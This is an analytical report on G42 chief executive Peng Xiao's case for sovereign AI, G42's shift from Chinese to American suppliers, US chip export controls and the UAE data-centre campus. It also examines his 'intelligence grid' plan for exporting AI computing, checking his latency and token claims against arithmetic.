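# Peng Xiao on sovereign AI, the UAE's role and AI governance

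## Peng Xiao, G42 and the turn from Chinese to American technology, 2018–2024

Peng Xiao is the group chief executive of G42, an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 builds data centres, sells AI systems to governments and businesses, and helped develop Jais, an Arabic language model. Xiao has argued in interviews and conference talks that a country needs its own AI capability. In 2023 and 2024, under pressure from US officials, G42 replaced its Chinese suppliers with American ones. That choice is the best starting point for understanding what he means by national capability.

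Sovereign AI is a state's ability to run AI under its own law and control, whoever owns the hardware or the models. It depends on compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The most advanced chips come from American companies, and US export controls require a company to get a government licence before selling advanced chips to certain countries or companies. The UAE became one of those countries under the Biden administration.

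### A company close to the state

Xiao spent about fifteen years at MicroStrategy, a software company in Virginia, where he was chief technology officer. In 2015 he became chief executive of Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance firm DarkMatter that is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name. He later gave up his American citizenship for Emirati citizenship.

G42 was founded in 2018. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, has been its chairman since 2021, according to the Washington Institute's *G42 and the China-UAE-US Triangle*. Tahnoon also oversees two of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Bloomberg reported in *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) that his private investment firm, Royal Group, is G42's parent company. G42 lists its other investors as Mubadala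 (another Abu Dhabi sovereign fund), the American private equity firm Silver Lake, the Dalio Family Office and, since 2024, Microsoft.

The ties involve policy as well as money. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council develops the emirate's AI policies and investment strategy. Tahnoon chairs it, and Xiao is a member, according to Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's *Peng Xiao*, a profile of the hospital's chairman. Xiao is also a founding trustee of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate research university that worked with G42 on Jais. Analysts at the Washington Institute called G42 "essentially the execution arm" of the national AI strategy.

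When Xiao talks about what nations need, he speaks as someone who helps shape the policy himself and who works for a man who runs much of the Emirati security and investment apparatus. His statements are still not government policy, and he and the government took noticeably different positions on China.

### The early case for digital independence

Xiao set out his early position in *Peng Xiao*, an interview with the research and publishing firm Oxford Business Group. The interview is undated, but he gave it no earlier than 2021, because he refers to the UAE's Personal Data Protection Law and Data Office as already existing, and the UAE legislated for both that year.

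His central claim was that "becoming an independent, sovereign state in the digital domain is essential" to economic development. He said Abu Dhabi wants to rely less on oil and more on knowledge, and can get more value from its data by storing, managing and analysing it. His first example was oil and gas, where better analysis improves reservoir simulation and the running of distribution. Health care, education and agriculture would follow. He added that AI was growing out of narrow uses into "a general utility", and he later compared it to electricity. He thought the UAE was well placed because it lets people test things, treats failure as a normal part of innovation, attracts foreign engineers, and allows companies to combine data from different industries while taking privacy law seriously.

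Most of this supports using AI, but it gives much less support for independence from foreign suppliers. An oil company can improve its reservoir models with software rented from a foreign supplier, and many do. To argue that digital sovereignty is essential because data analysis is valuable, Xiao also had to assume that a foreign supplier, or the government behind it, might one day cut off the service, read the data or dictate its use. He did not defend that assumption in the interview or discuss who made G42's own machines. Within a few years, the US government's actions had given him a good example of the risk of relying on a foreign supplier.

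### The allegations of November 2023

*Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023), published in the New York Times on 27 November 2023, reported that the CIA and other agencies had warned about G42's work with large Chinese companies, including Huawei, the telecommunications group under US sanctions. The article drew on interviews with officials, analysts and executives, some anonymous. Officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese state, and that its genomics dealings could give them the genetic data of millions of Americans. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had brought up G42 with Tahnoon at the White House that June, and American officials had mentioned the possibility of sanctions.

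Mazzetti and Wong reported that the CIA had compiled a classified profile of Xiao, though they could not establish its conclusions. They also returned to ToTok, a messaging app that American intelligence agencies had identified in 2019 as an Emirati spying tool. According to the American assessment, Pax AI, a firm run by Xiao, stored the data that the app harvested. Company representatives had denied in 2019 that ToTok was built for spying.

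G42 declined the newspaper's request to interview Xiao and did not answer its questions about particular Chinese partners. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, said in a statement that the company had begun talks with Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure, was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware", and complied fully with US rules.

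A few days later The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, added details from corporate records. G42 had two subsidiaries in China, headed by a former chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI company that the US government had sanctioned over the surveillance of Uyghurs. The records listed Xiao as executive director of Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary and vice-chairman of HeyGears, a 3D-printing company in Guangzhou in which G42 had invested.

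The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The commercial links are well documented in company records, public announcements and Al Kaissi's own statement. In 2023, the diversion of American technology was feared but not documented. A more specific charge came in 2025, when the Financial Times reported on US intelligence from 2022. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, summarises the charge as being that G42 passed flight software technology to Huawei, which benefited the Chinese military's air-to-air missiles. G42 called the charge "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Because the intelligence is secret, readers have little basis for deciding between the newspaper's description of it and G42's denial.

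Xiao gave his first public answer on 29 November 2023, at the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi. He told the audience he had not "finished reading" the article because "something more important happened". *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023) recorded his main assurance, that G42 allowed "no leakage of sensitive information" through its data-centre link with the United States. He said G42 was accountable for keeping safe any data its American partners shared with it. According to Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations*, he also said that G42 sent Arabic data to California to train models on supercomputers from its American partner Cerebras, and that nothing leaked there either. He called the safety of the company's systems "fairly well addressed" but gave no specifics, adding only that a vendor loses control of a product once customers have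 it.

This was a thin reply to the allegations. American officials worried about technology and data going from the United States through G42 to China, but the California example concerns Emirati data going to the United States, which nobody had complained about. The assurance about the data-centre link is more relevant, but Xiao gave no audit or technical control that would let an outsider check it. He did not address the Huawei equipment, the genomics partnership or ToTok in either account. He confirmed the change of citizenship and said he had come to the UAE almost nine years earlier in answer to "a call to action from this nation".

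### Choosing a side

Xiao gave a substantive answer about a week later, in an interview with the Financial Times that Fortune summarised on 7 December 2023. He said G42 would phase out Huawei hardware and buy from American suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. "We can't." One reason was pressure from the US government and US partners, who had given G42 the impression that it needed to be very cautious. G42 could not deepen its American relationships while doing much more with its Chinese ones. The other reason was the quality of its Chinese AI partners: "Frankly speaking, they're not leaders in this domain."

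G42's motive matters because a preference for better technology would make the break with China an ordinary purchasing decision, while fear of being cut off by a foreign government would show how little choice a company in its position has. G42's later account leaned towards the commercial explanation. Its chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, called the break "commercial and technological", according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 severed ties with China for commercial and technological reasons*. Xiao was franker about the pressure in December, and his account fits better with the months of talks that Mazzetti and Wong described.

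The pressure continued after his announcement. On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to the US Commerce Department asking it to consider adding G42 and thirteen subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. He alleged that Xiao operated and was affiliated with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military and human rights abuses. He also asked officials to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using MBZUAI and its academic contacts to transfer technology illicitly. Gallagher cited documents his committee had reviewed, but the letter also relies on the New York Times and The Wire China, so it is only partly independent evidence.

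EnterpriseAM's *G42 caught in crossfire of US-China trade war* reported that G42 "categorically denied" any ties to the Chinese government. The company also said that its strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies". This is hard to reconcile with early 2023, when G42's investment arm, 42XFund, bought about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. G42 could argue that its statement concerned advanced technology and that a small shareholding is a passive investment, but the purchase was still odd for a company that had already committed to American partners.

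### How complete was the divestment?

In February 2024 42XFund said it had sold all its Chinese investments. It would not discuss individual deals or the size of those holdings, according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. Xiao confirmed the sale in Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024), saying, "All of our China investments that were previously made are already divested." He added that G42 therefore no longer needed a physical presence in China. Gallagher welcomed the news. Neither Xiao nor the fund named the buyer.

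In July, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the management of 42XFund, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a conglomerate chaired by Tahnoon and majority-owned by Royal Group, G42's parent. The Chinese assets had thus left G42 but stayed within the business empire of Tahnoon, G42's chairman. G42 referred questions to 42XFund, which did not respond. Lunate declined to comment, and the UAE government did not reply.

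Xiao's sentence may well be true as he phrased it, since he spoke of G42's investments and G42 had shed them. It is impossible to say whether the transfer broke a promise, because the terms of G42's understanding with the Biden administration were secret. But the American complaint had been about a network of companies under one sheikh, and moving shares within that network does little to address it. A team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, visited the UAE in late 2024 and concluded in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* that the transfer looked "more of a reorganization than true divestment".

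The evidence on hardware is better. A G42 representative told the CSIS team that the company had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although another conceded that much of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited the sites and watched workers remove Huawei machines. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, but its account rests on what its staff saw, and nobody has offered comparable evidence about the shares.

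The break with Chinese technology also covered only one company, G42, and one field, AI. In February 2024, the same month Xiao said the Chinese investments were gone, the state-owned telecommunications company e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei that covered its data centres, among other things. e& owns 40 per cent of the data-centre developer Khazna, and G42 owns the rest. In 2022 an adviser to the UAE's president had said that the country had "no interest in choosing sides between great powers", and two years later that still described national policy fairly well.

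### Microsoft's money and its conditions

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, drawn up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It committed them to US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI.

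Microsoft described those commitments only in general terms. According to press accounts cited by CSIS, the deal forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. This is a real restriction for G42, whose subsidiary Presight sells technology to police forces. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a positive development because it gave G42 an alternative to Huawei.

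The investment did not guarantee access to the chips, because the deal's second phase required US export licences. In July, two Republican committee chairmen asked for a classified briefing on G42, and Pentagon officials doubted that the company would ever fully leave China. Late in 2024 the US government reportedly approved licences for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. By then G42 and Khazna were building three data centres in the country for Microsoft to run, with room for the equivalent of nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

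In October 2024, Xiao was asked whether the United States was using chip limits as diplomatic leverage. He said it was natural for a country that had invented a technology to want to keep its edge and guard against misuse. He added that the UAE had shown it could keep the technology safe, and so the "door is opening up for us to do a lot more". Others at G42 complained in private, including an executive who told the CSIS team that compliance had pushed costs too high and that customers were leaving for competitors with looser controls.

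At the end of 2024, the idea of an "independent, sovereign state in the digital domain" held up reasonably well for data but less well for independence. Core42, a G42 subsidiary, sells a "sovereign controls" platform that runs on Azure and keeps customers' data in line with UAE regulations. Emirati law can therefore govern a bank's records in an American cloud, which counts as sovereign AI if the term means running AI under one's own law, whoever owns the machines. But US officials still decided whether G42 received its next shipment of chips, and American conditions determined what it could do with them. In Xiao's defence, G42 had depended on a foreign supplier before, and a country without a chip industry has no source of chips that is free of conditions, so he accepted the American terms to get the better hardware.

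Microsoft officials told the CSIS team that approval of their chip exports would let them "lock" the UAE into an American technological ecosystem. To avoid that kind of dependence, Core42's managers planned to build on chips from several makers and "abstract the silicon away", so that customers would not need to care whose hardware they were using. The alternative suppliers they had arranged, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are both American companies and were subject to US export controls.

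## The UAE as an American AI partner, 2025–2026

In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus there, planned to draw up to 5 gigawatts of electrical power. It would be the largest AI site outside the United States. G42 leads the project. Xiao had already accepted American conditions in return for American chips. He now argued that the United States can trust the UAE and that each country needs what the other has.

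### Xiao's case for the partnership

He made the argument most fully in a Bloomberg Television interview at Davos in January 2026. *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO* (Reddy, 2026) reported it for the Abu Dhabi news outlet Aletihad. Xiao said the UAE has "reliable, affordable energy" and good connections to the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also builds fast, with more than 7,000 workers and over 100 cranes on the desert site around the clock. And it committed early, setting up a ministry for AI in 2017 and a dedicated university soon after.

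Xiao then argued that it would be a mistake to pause AI, as some groups want to do because they worry about jobs, electricity and a technological race between countries. He said that "if the US or its allies pause, others will not", and that if "our technology" did not reach markets first, "we risk losing influence and market share". Here "we" means the American camp, including G42. On this view, the UAE is useful to the United States as a route to customers who might otherwise buy from its rivals.

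David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a similar argument on a panel with Xiao that week. According to a G42 press release (2026), Sacks stressed the importance of trusted partners that can deliver gigawatts of power and run AI on American technology. Xiao added that spreading AI abroad helps sustain US leadership.

The claim about capital is the easiest to believe. The UAE has committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion framework for investing in the American economy, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. American AI companies want the money. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) described reported talks about Gulf funds joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

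At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Few grids have that much to spare, so the UAE's energy advantage probably lies in how quickly the state can add power stations. The government's early commitment to AI shows that it is serious, but has little bearing on whether it can be trusted, which is what American critics dispute.

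### The campus and its first 200 megawatts

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. It is for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, a copy of a company release. Booth (2025) reported in *G42*, a TIME profile, that G42 would build the campus and operate it jointly with American companies, including OpenAI.

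The remaining 4 gigawatts need tenants. In September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI but had no agreements, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

Xiao told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the first 200 megawatts would come online within a couple of months and that G42 would then add 200 to 500 megawatts a quarter. At that pace, the remaining 4.8 gigawatts would take about two and a half to six years.

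The first 200 megawatts did not come online in the spring, as Xiao had forecast. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave their start date only as 2026. On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power*, a newswire item, described them as "supposed to be live this year". By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that they were running. The project could still meet its official target of 2026, but Xiao's forecast was wrong by more than half a year.

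### Chip licences and the A:5 upgrade

The chips have also come more slowly than the announcements suggested. A preliminary agreement in May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a report hostile to the deal. The first large approval, that November, was much smaller. The Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

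The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). G42 must run the chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of compliance controls it designed under Commerce Department guidelines. Bernama's *G42 Welcomes US Authorisation To Export Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2025) reported that Xiao also promised to match G42's infrastructure investments in the UAE with investments in the United States, for "symmetry and trust at every layer". By January he also had licences for chips from AMD and Cerebras. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first Nvidia chips had arrived.

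Meanwhile the UAE had joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to chips. It signed the declaration on 14 January 2026, alongside countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 wanted to help build that supply chain as well as data centres.

In July 2026 the UAE also received an "A:5 designation", which the embassy describes as entry into "an elite tier" of trusted partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, confirms in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that it moved the country into Country Group A:5. Members of this group can receive many military and dual-use goods without individual licences. The bureau's reasons included the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

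*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule published in the Federal Register, keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent to the UAE and exempts only the recipients on a list. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised clients that the upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports".

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a licence | Licence exception for military and dual-use goods | Expiry |
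|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only after approval | Only after approval | Not applicable |

G42 has the least secure place on the list, because its exemption lapses in April 2027 unless it has become a US company or won a new approval by then. Mattone (2026) wrote in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 must become American within nine months, but it can also reapply. G42 still seems to take the deadline seriously. Its executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web summarised.

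### Diversion to China

G42's promises did not end American fears about China, and some Pentagon officials still had doubts in 2025, as Fortune (2025) noted. Smugglers could ship the chips out of the UAE, or a Chinese customer could rent time on them over the internet. Mattone reported that critics of the July decision feared such rentals.

G42's answer is a monitoring system it calls a common operating picture. According to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, the system monitors chips continuously, checks each chip's location and tracks its use cryptographically. The location checks would catch smuggling, while the usage records and checks on users' identity are meant to catch improper rental. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" and pointed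 out that G42 had volunteered it. Talal Al Kaissi, by then chief executive of Core42, also defended the July decision, saying it would strengthen AI security and calling some of the commentary on it "inaccurate", according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

This is a much better answer than the bare assurances Xiao gave in 2023, because it would produce records that American officials could check. But it is unfinished. The embassy describes the system as a pilot, and after a meeting in March 2026 the State Department said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 owns the framework and can therefore shape the standards by which others judge it. Also, a log can show which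 company ran a job, but it may not reveal that the company was a front for someone else.

### Strategic computing on foreign soil

Even if China never obtained the chips or remote access to them, the United States would be placing a large amount of strategic computing in another country. Booth called it a "thorny trade-off" to give an autocratic state with a record of surveillance and human rights abuses a greater hand in AI. Faheem Ahamed, G42's chief marketing officer, replied that the UAE has "one of the strongest democratic values as a society". This is an odd defence, because the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and it does not address the point about surveillance.

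US officials have focused on the loss of capacity at home, saying the UAE has promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East, has asked how the United States could win the AI race without partners who have capital and energy. He now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE.

Matching investment reasonably addresses the concern that putting chips in Abu Dhabi leaves fewer data centres in the United States. It does not address jurisdiction, because machines in Abu Dhabi remain subject to the Emirati state's power regardless of who rents them.

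### The Trump family's business

The conflict-of-interest objection involves Xiao personally. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, agreed to pay about half a billion dollars for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, drawing on press reports, say that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front. Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board.

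The Democrats list ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip agreement of May 2025 and the November approval for G42, and write that these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Their report is partisan, and the order of events cannot prove that the money bought the decisions. Ties were already growing closer under President Biden, who made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. In its statement on the July upgrade, G42 credited "years of constructive engagement across multiple U.S. administrations".

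Still, the Biden administration had been far more cautious about chips. Americans who hear Xiao call G42 a trusted partner have good reason to want to know that he took a board seat in President Trump's family business.

### War in the Gulf

In February 2026 war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location, near an air base that hosts US troops.

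Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection against air attack. The rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably move from a single campus to sites across the country, some underground, and the most sensitive facilities might go inside mountains. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project was under "continuous review" for security and resilience. Reuters did not quote Xiao.

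The attacks weaken his argument more than the reply suggests. He had offered the UAE as a reliable place for computing that the United States needs, and Gulf states had long sold themselves to investors as safe havens. Dispersal and bunkers would reduce the danger, but they would make construction slower and more expensive, and speed and low cost were part of the offer. The alliance with the United States also adds to the risk. Support for the American campaign helped the UAE earn its export upgrade, and Iran chose its targets from among the countries that host American troops.

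### Sovereignty under a foreign licence

If sovereign AI means control rather than domestic chipmaking, the UAE has a good deal of it in daily use but much less over future chip supply. Its government agencies can now import advanced chips without a licence, and they would still have the machines already installed if the United States later refused exports. However, the Commerce Department issued the July rule without a public comment period and could probably tighten it as quickly. If G42 completes the monitoring system, it would also let American officials see in real time how Emirati clusters are used.

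Xiao's best defence is that the dependence is mutual. If OpenAI and other American companies run important services from Abu Dhabi, Washington would hurt them by cutting off the campus. The July rule weakens this protection because G42's American tenants hold their own exemptions with no expiry date, so the US government could let G42's exemption lapse and keep supplying them. G42 could keep its chips by becoming an American company, but the UAE's national AI company would then no longer be under Emirati control.

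The same dependence limits what kind of hub the UAE can be. It can serve customers on several continents from Abu Dhabi, including countries that also buy Chinese equipment, as long as US rules allow those customers. It can hardly position itself between the American and Chinese blocs in advanced AI, and its government no longer claims to. Al Otaiba said the UAE was "not hedging" and "not diversifying away."

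Open-weight models could somewhat reduce the UAE's dependence on foreign AI developers. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it, adapt it and run it on their own machines. In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, and Xiao said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). OpenAI can withdraw access to a model it hosts, but a model that an Emirati ministry has already downloaded would be hard to take back. The ministry could also adapt the model to Arabic or to local law without asking the developer. It would still need chips to run the model, and Nvidia, which sells them, benefits when more people use open models.

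## The intelligence grid and the export of computing, 2025–2026

Xiao wants to sell much of the Abu Dhabi campus's output abroad through what he calls the "intelligence grid". This network would generate AI in large data centres and supply it to many countries the way power companies supply electricity. GZERO Media's *We're on path to building an intelligence grid, says Peng Xiao* records him using the phrase at Davos in January 2025, in a talk where he also called for coordinated global governance and said, "We cannot afford for intelligence not to be equally distributed."

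G42 gave a fuller account later that year in a company statement carried by Zawya, a business news site. A spokesperson described the grid as a connected set of technologies rather than a single product. Xiao said that people have had electricity for more than 140 years, yet millions in the Global South still have no reliable supply. He argued that the builders of AI infrastructure "cannot afford to repeat that mistake" and must design the grid for universal access from the outset.

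### The parts of the analogy

Talal Al Kaissi of G42, not Xiao, gave the most detailed version of the comparison. Dayanand, in *The next global crisis?*, quoted him as saying that electricity needed power generation, substations and transmission lines, and that intelligence needs a grid too. Al Kaissi did not say what corresponds to each part, but G42's descriptions of its companies suggest the following pairs.

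| Electricity grid | Intelligence grid | G42 companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | Data centre that runs AI models | Khazna (buildings), Inception (models) |
| Transmission line | Fibre-optic cables and satellite links | Space42 (satellites) |
| Substation | Cloud platform that adapts the service to each country's rules | Core42 |
| Customer | Ministry, hospital, business or individual | Presight and AstraTech sell to them |
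| Kilowatt-hour | Token | None |

Developers measure a model's input and output in tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word. A data centre produces tokens through inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. According to Reddy, Xiao wants G42 to be the "keystone" of the grid.

At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2026, Xiao also presented G42's plan for an "agent factory". An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Essaid reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 to build 'agent factory' to manage self-running AI systems* that the factory would automate the creation of agents and put them to work in health care, education, legal services and energy. Xiao's example was a project with Abu Dhabi's health department that gives agents to primary-care doctors.

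In the electricity analogy, agents are more like appliances than power, because they consume the supply. Early electricity companies sold irons and cookers to raise demand for their power, and G42 has a similar reason to build agents.

### How far 100 trillion tokens would go

Essaid wrote that G42's planned computing centre will be able to produce up to 100 trillion tokens a day, but did not quote Xiao giving this figure. In his January 2026 interview with Bloomberg Television, Xiao said that Abu Dhabi can serve "nearly four billion people with low latency". Divided among four billion people, 100 trillion tokens a day would be 25,000 tokens each, or nearly 19,000 words.

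That is plenty for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions, but an agent can use 25,000 tokens in minutes, since it may read long documents and review its own work at every step. The same output could therefore serve four billion occasional users or far fewer people with agents running overnight. The agent factory is meant for the second kind of use.

The production figure is also uncertain. Al Kaissi said that one gigawatt, a fifth of the planned campus, would produce "quadrillions of tokens per day". A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, so even two quadrillion would be twenty times Essaid's figure. The two figures could both be right if they refer to different models, since a small model needs far less computing per token than a large one. But this makes the token a poor counterpart to the kilowatt-hour, which is equally useful whichever power station it comes from, because a thousand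 tokens from a weak model may not replace ten from a strong one.

### Distance and latency

In December 2026, at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai, Xiao gave his most specific figures for latency, the delay between sending a request to a data centre and receiving the reply. According to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعمل على تطوير شبكات للذكاء الاصطناعي تمتد إلى الهند* (2026), he estimated that Emirati data centres can reach Singapore in under 50 milliseconds, more than half of Europe in under 60 and nearly half of Africa in under 100.

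Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a minimum delay for any cable. Milan is about 4,650 kilometres from Abu Dhabi in a straight line, so a signal needs at least 23 milliseconds to get there and 46.5 for the round trip. Singapore is about 5,900 kilometres away, so the minimum is 29.5 milliseconds one way and 59 for the round trip.

Xiao's figure for Singapore can therefore be correct only for one-way travel. A user there would wait at least 59 milliseconds for a reply, and longer in practice, because cables follow coastlines and processing the request takes time. The claim about Europe is possible, but a reply could reach Milan within 60 milliseconds only if the cable route were less than 30 per cent longer than the straight line. The 100-millisecond limit for Africa is easier to meet, because it allows 10,000 kilometres of cable each way and every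 point on the African mainland is closer to Abu Dhabi than that.

G42 and Al Kaissi instead claim that half the world's population is within 3,200 kilometres, with latency under 60 milliseconds. The latency is realistic, but the population figure is too high. A circle of that size leaves out China, Bangladesh, most of sub-Saharan Africa and nearly all of the European Union, and by a rough count holds about a third of the world's people. The larger area Xiao describes, "from Singapore to Milan", could well contain four billion.

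For most current uses, the error about Singapore hardly matters. A chatbot takes seconds to write a long answer, so few users would notice another 50 milliseconds. Live translation and the remote control of machines are more sensitive to delay. But if small delays rarely matter, the UAE's location is also less of an advantage than Xiao suggests, because data centres in Virginia or Norway could serve many of the same users.

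The four billion figure counts people within range, and Al Kaissi's own statistics show that far fewer may be able to use the grid. He said that about 770 million people have no electricity, and that the total rises to about 2.9 billion when people without internet access are included and to 3.9 billion with those who lack digital skills. Many of them live in the parts of Africa and South Asia that the grid is supposed to serve, and a faster connection to Abu Dhabi does not help people without electricity. EconoTimes also noted in October 2026 that G42's announcement of the campus names no overseas customers and contains no forecast of export revenue.

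### Selling intelligence instead of energy

Xiao made the commercial case at the Dubai AI Festival in October 2026, saying the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). This is his ambition, not an official target. Under its April 2026 framework, which concerns domestic use, the government aims to apply AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

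The idea has a sound basis, because electricity is hard to send across oceans, but a data centre can use it to produce tokens, which can be sent cheaply by cable. At GITEX Xiao said that the UAE was developing AI networks that would extend to India, and Mumbai is only about 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi. He also predicted that the cost of intelligence will eventually equal the cost of energy. If chips and models become cheap and widely available, electricity will be the main expense, and countries with cheap power will have the advantage.

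Xiao's prediction is a long way from coming true. Al Kaissi put the cost of AI data centres at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, or $6 billion to $10 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. One gigawatt running continuously uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $880 million at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. On these figures, energy is roughly a tenth of the total, so hardware would have to become far cheaper first.

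His other economic claim is that the world will remain short of compute even if developers stop training new models. In January he had told Bloomberg that only a handful of large companies would keep investing heavily in training infrastructure, while demand for inference already far exceeded supply. At GITEX he argued that running the existing models throughout government and the economy would take more capacity than the world has. G42 had listed job categories and government priorities, estimated how much compute each sector would need to become more productive, and concluded that it had to build more capacity.

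He is probably right that most organisations use today's models far less than they could. But how much compute a ministry could use is different from demand, which depends on what the ministry will pay. G42 also has an interest in a high estimate. The two predictions can both be true only if the shortage comes first and then ends, because a lasting shortage would keep the price of tokens well above the cost of the energy.

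If it does end, the exporter's profits will shrink. A country that sells tokens at about the cost of energy earns little more than it would by selling the electricity. The UAE could still profit if its power were cheaper than its competitors', as low-cost oil producers do, but it would then have moved from one commodity business to another.

### Digital embassies and Greenshield

A foreign government that buys computing from Abu Dhabi takes on the kind of dependence that the UAE has on the United States. G42 aims to address this dependence through digital embassies, in which data and computing sit in one country but fall under another country's law by agreement between the governments. The company launched its scheme in January 2026 together with Greenshield, a set of controls that Core42 operates. G42's launch statement quotes Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, and two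 G42 executives, Ali Al Amine and Al Kaissi, but not Xiao. Xiao discussed the offer at the February summit, saying that G42 was "ready to share our resources" with countries that lack the infrastructure.

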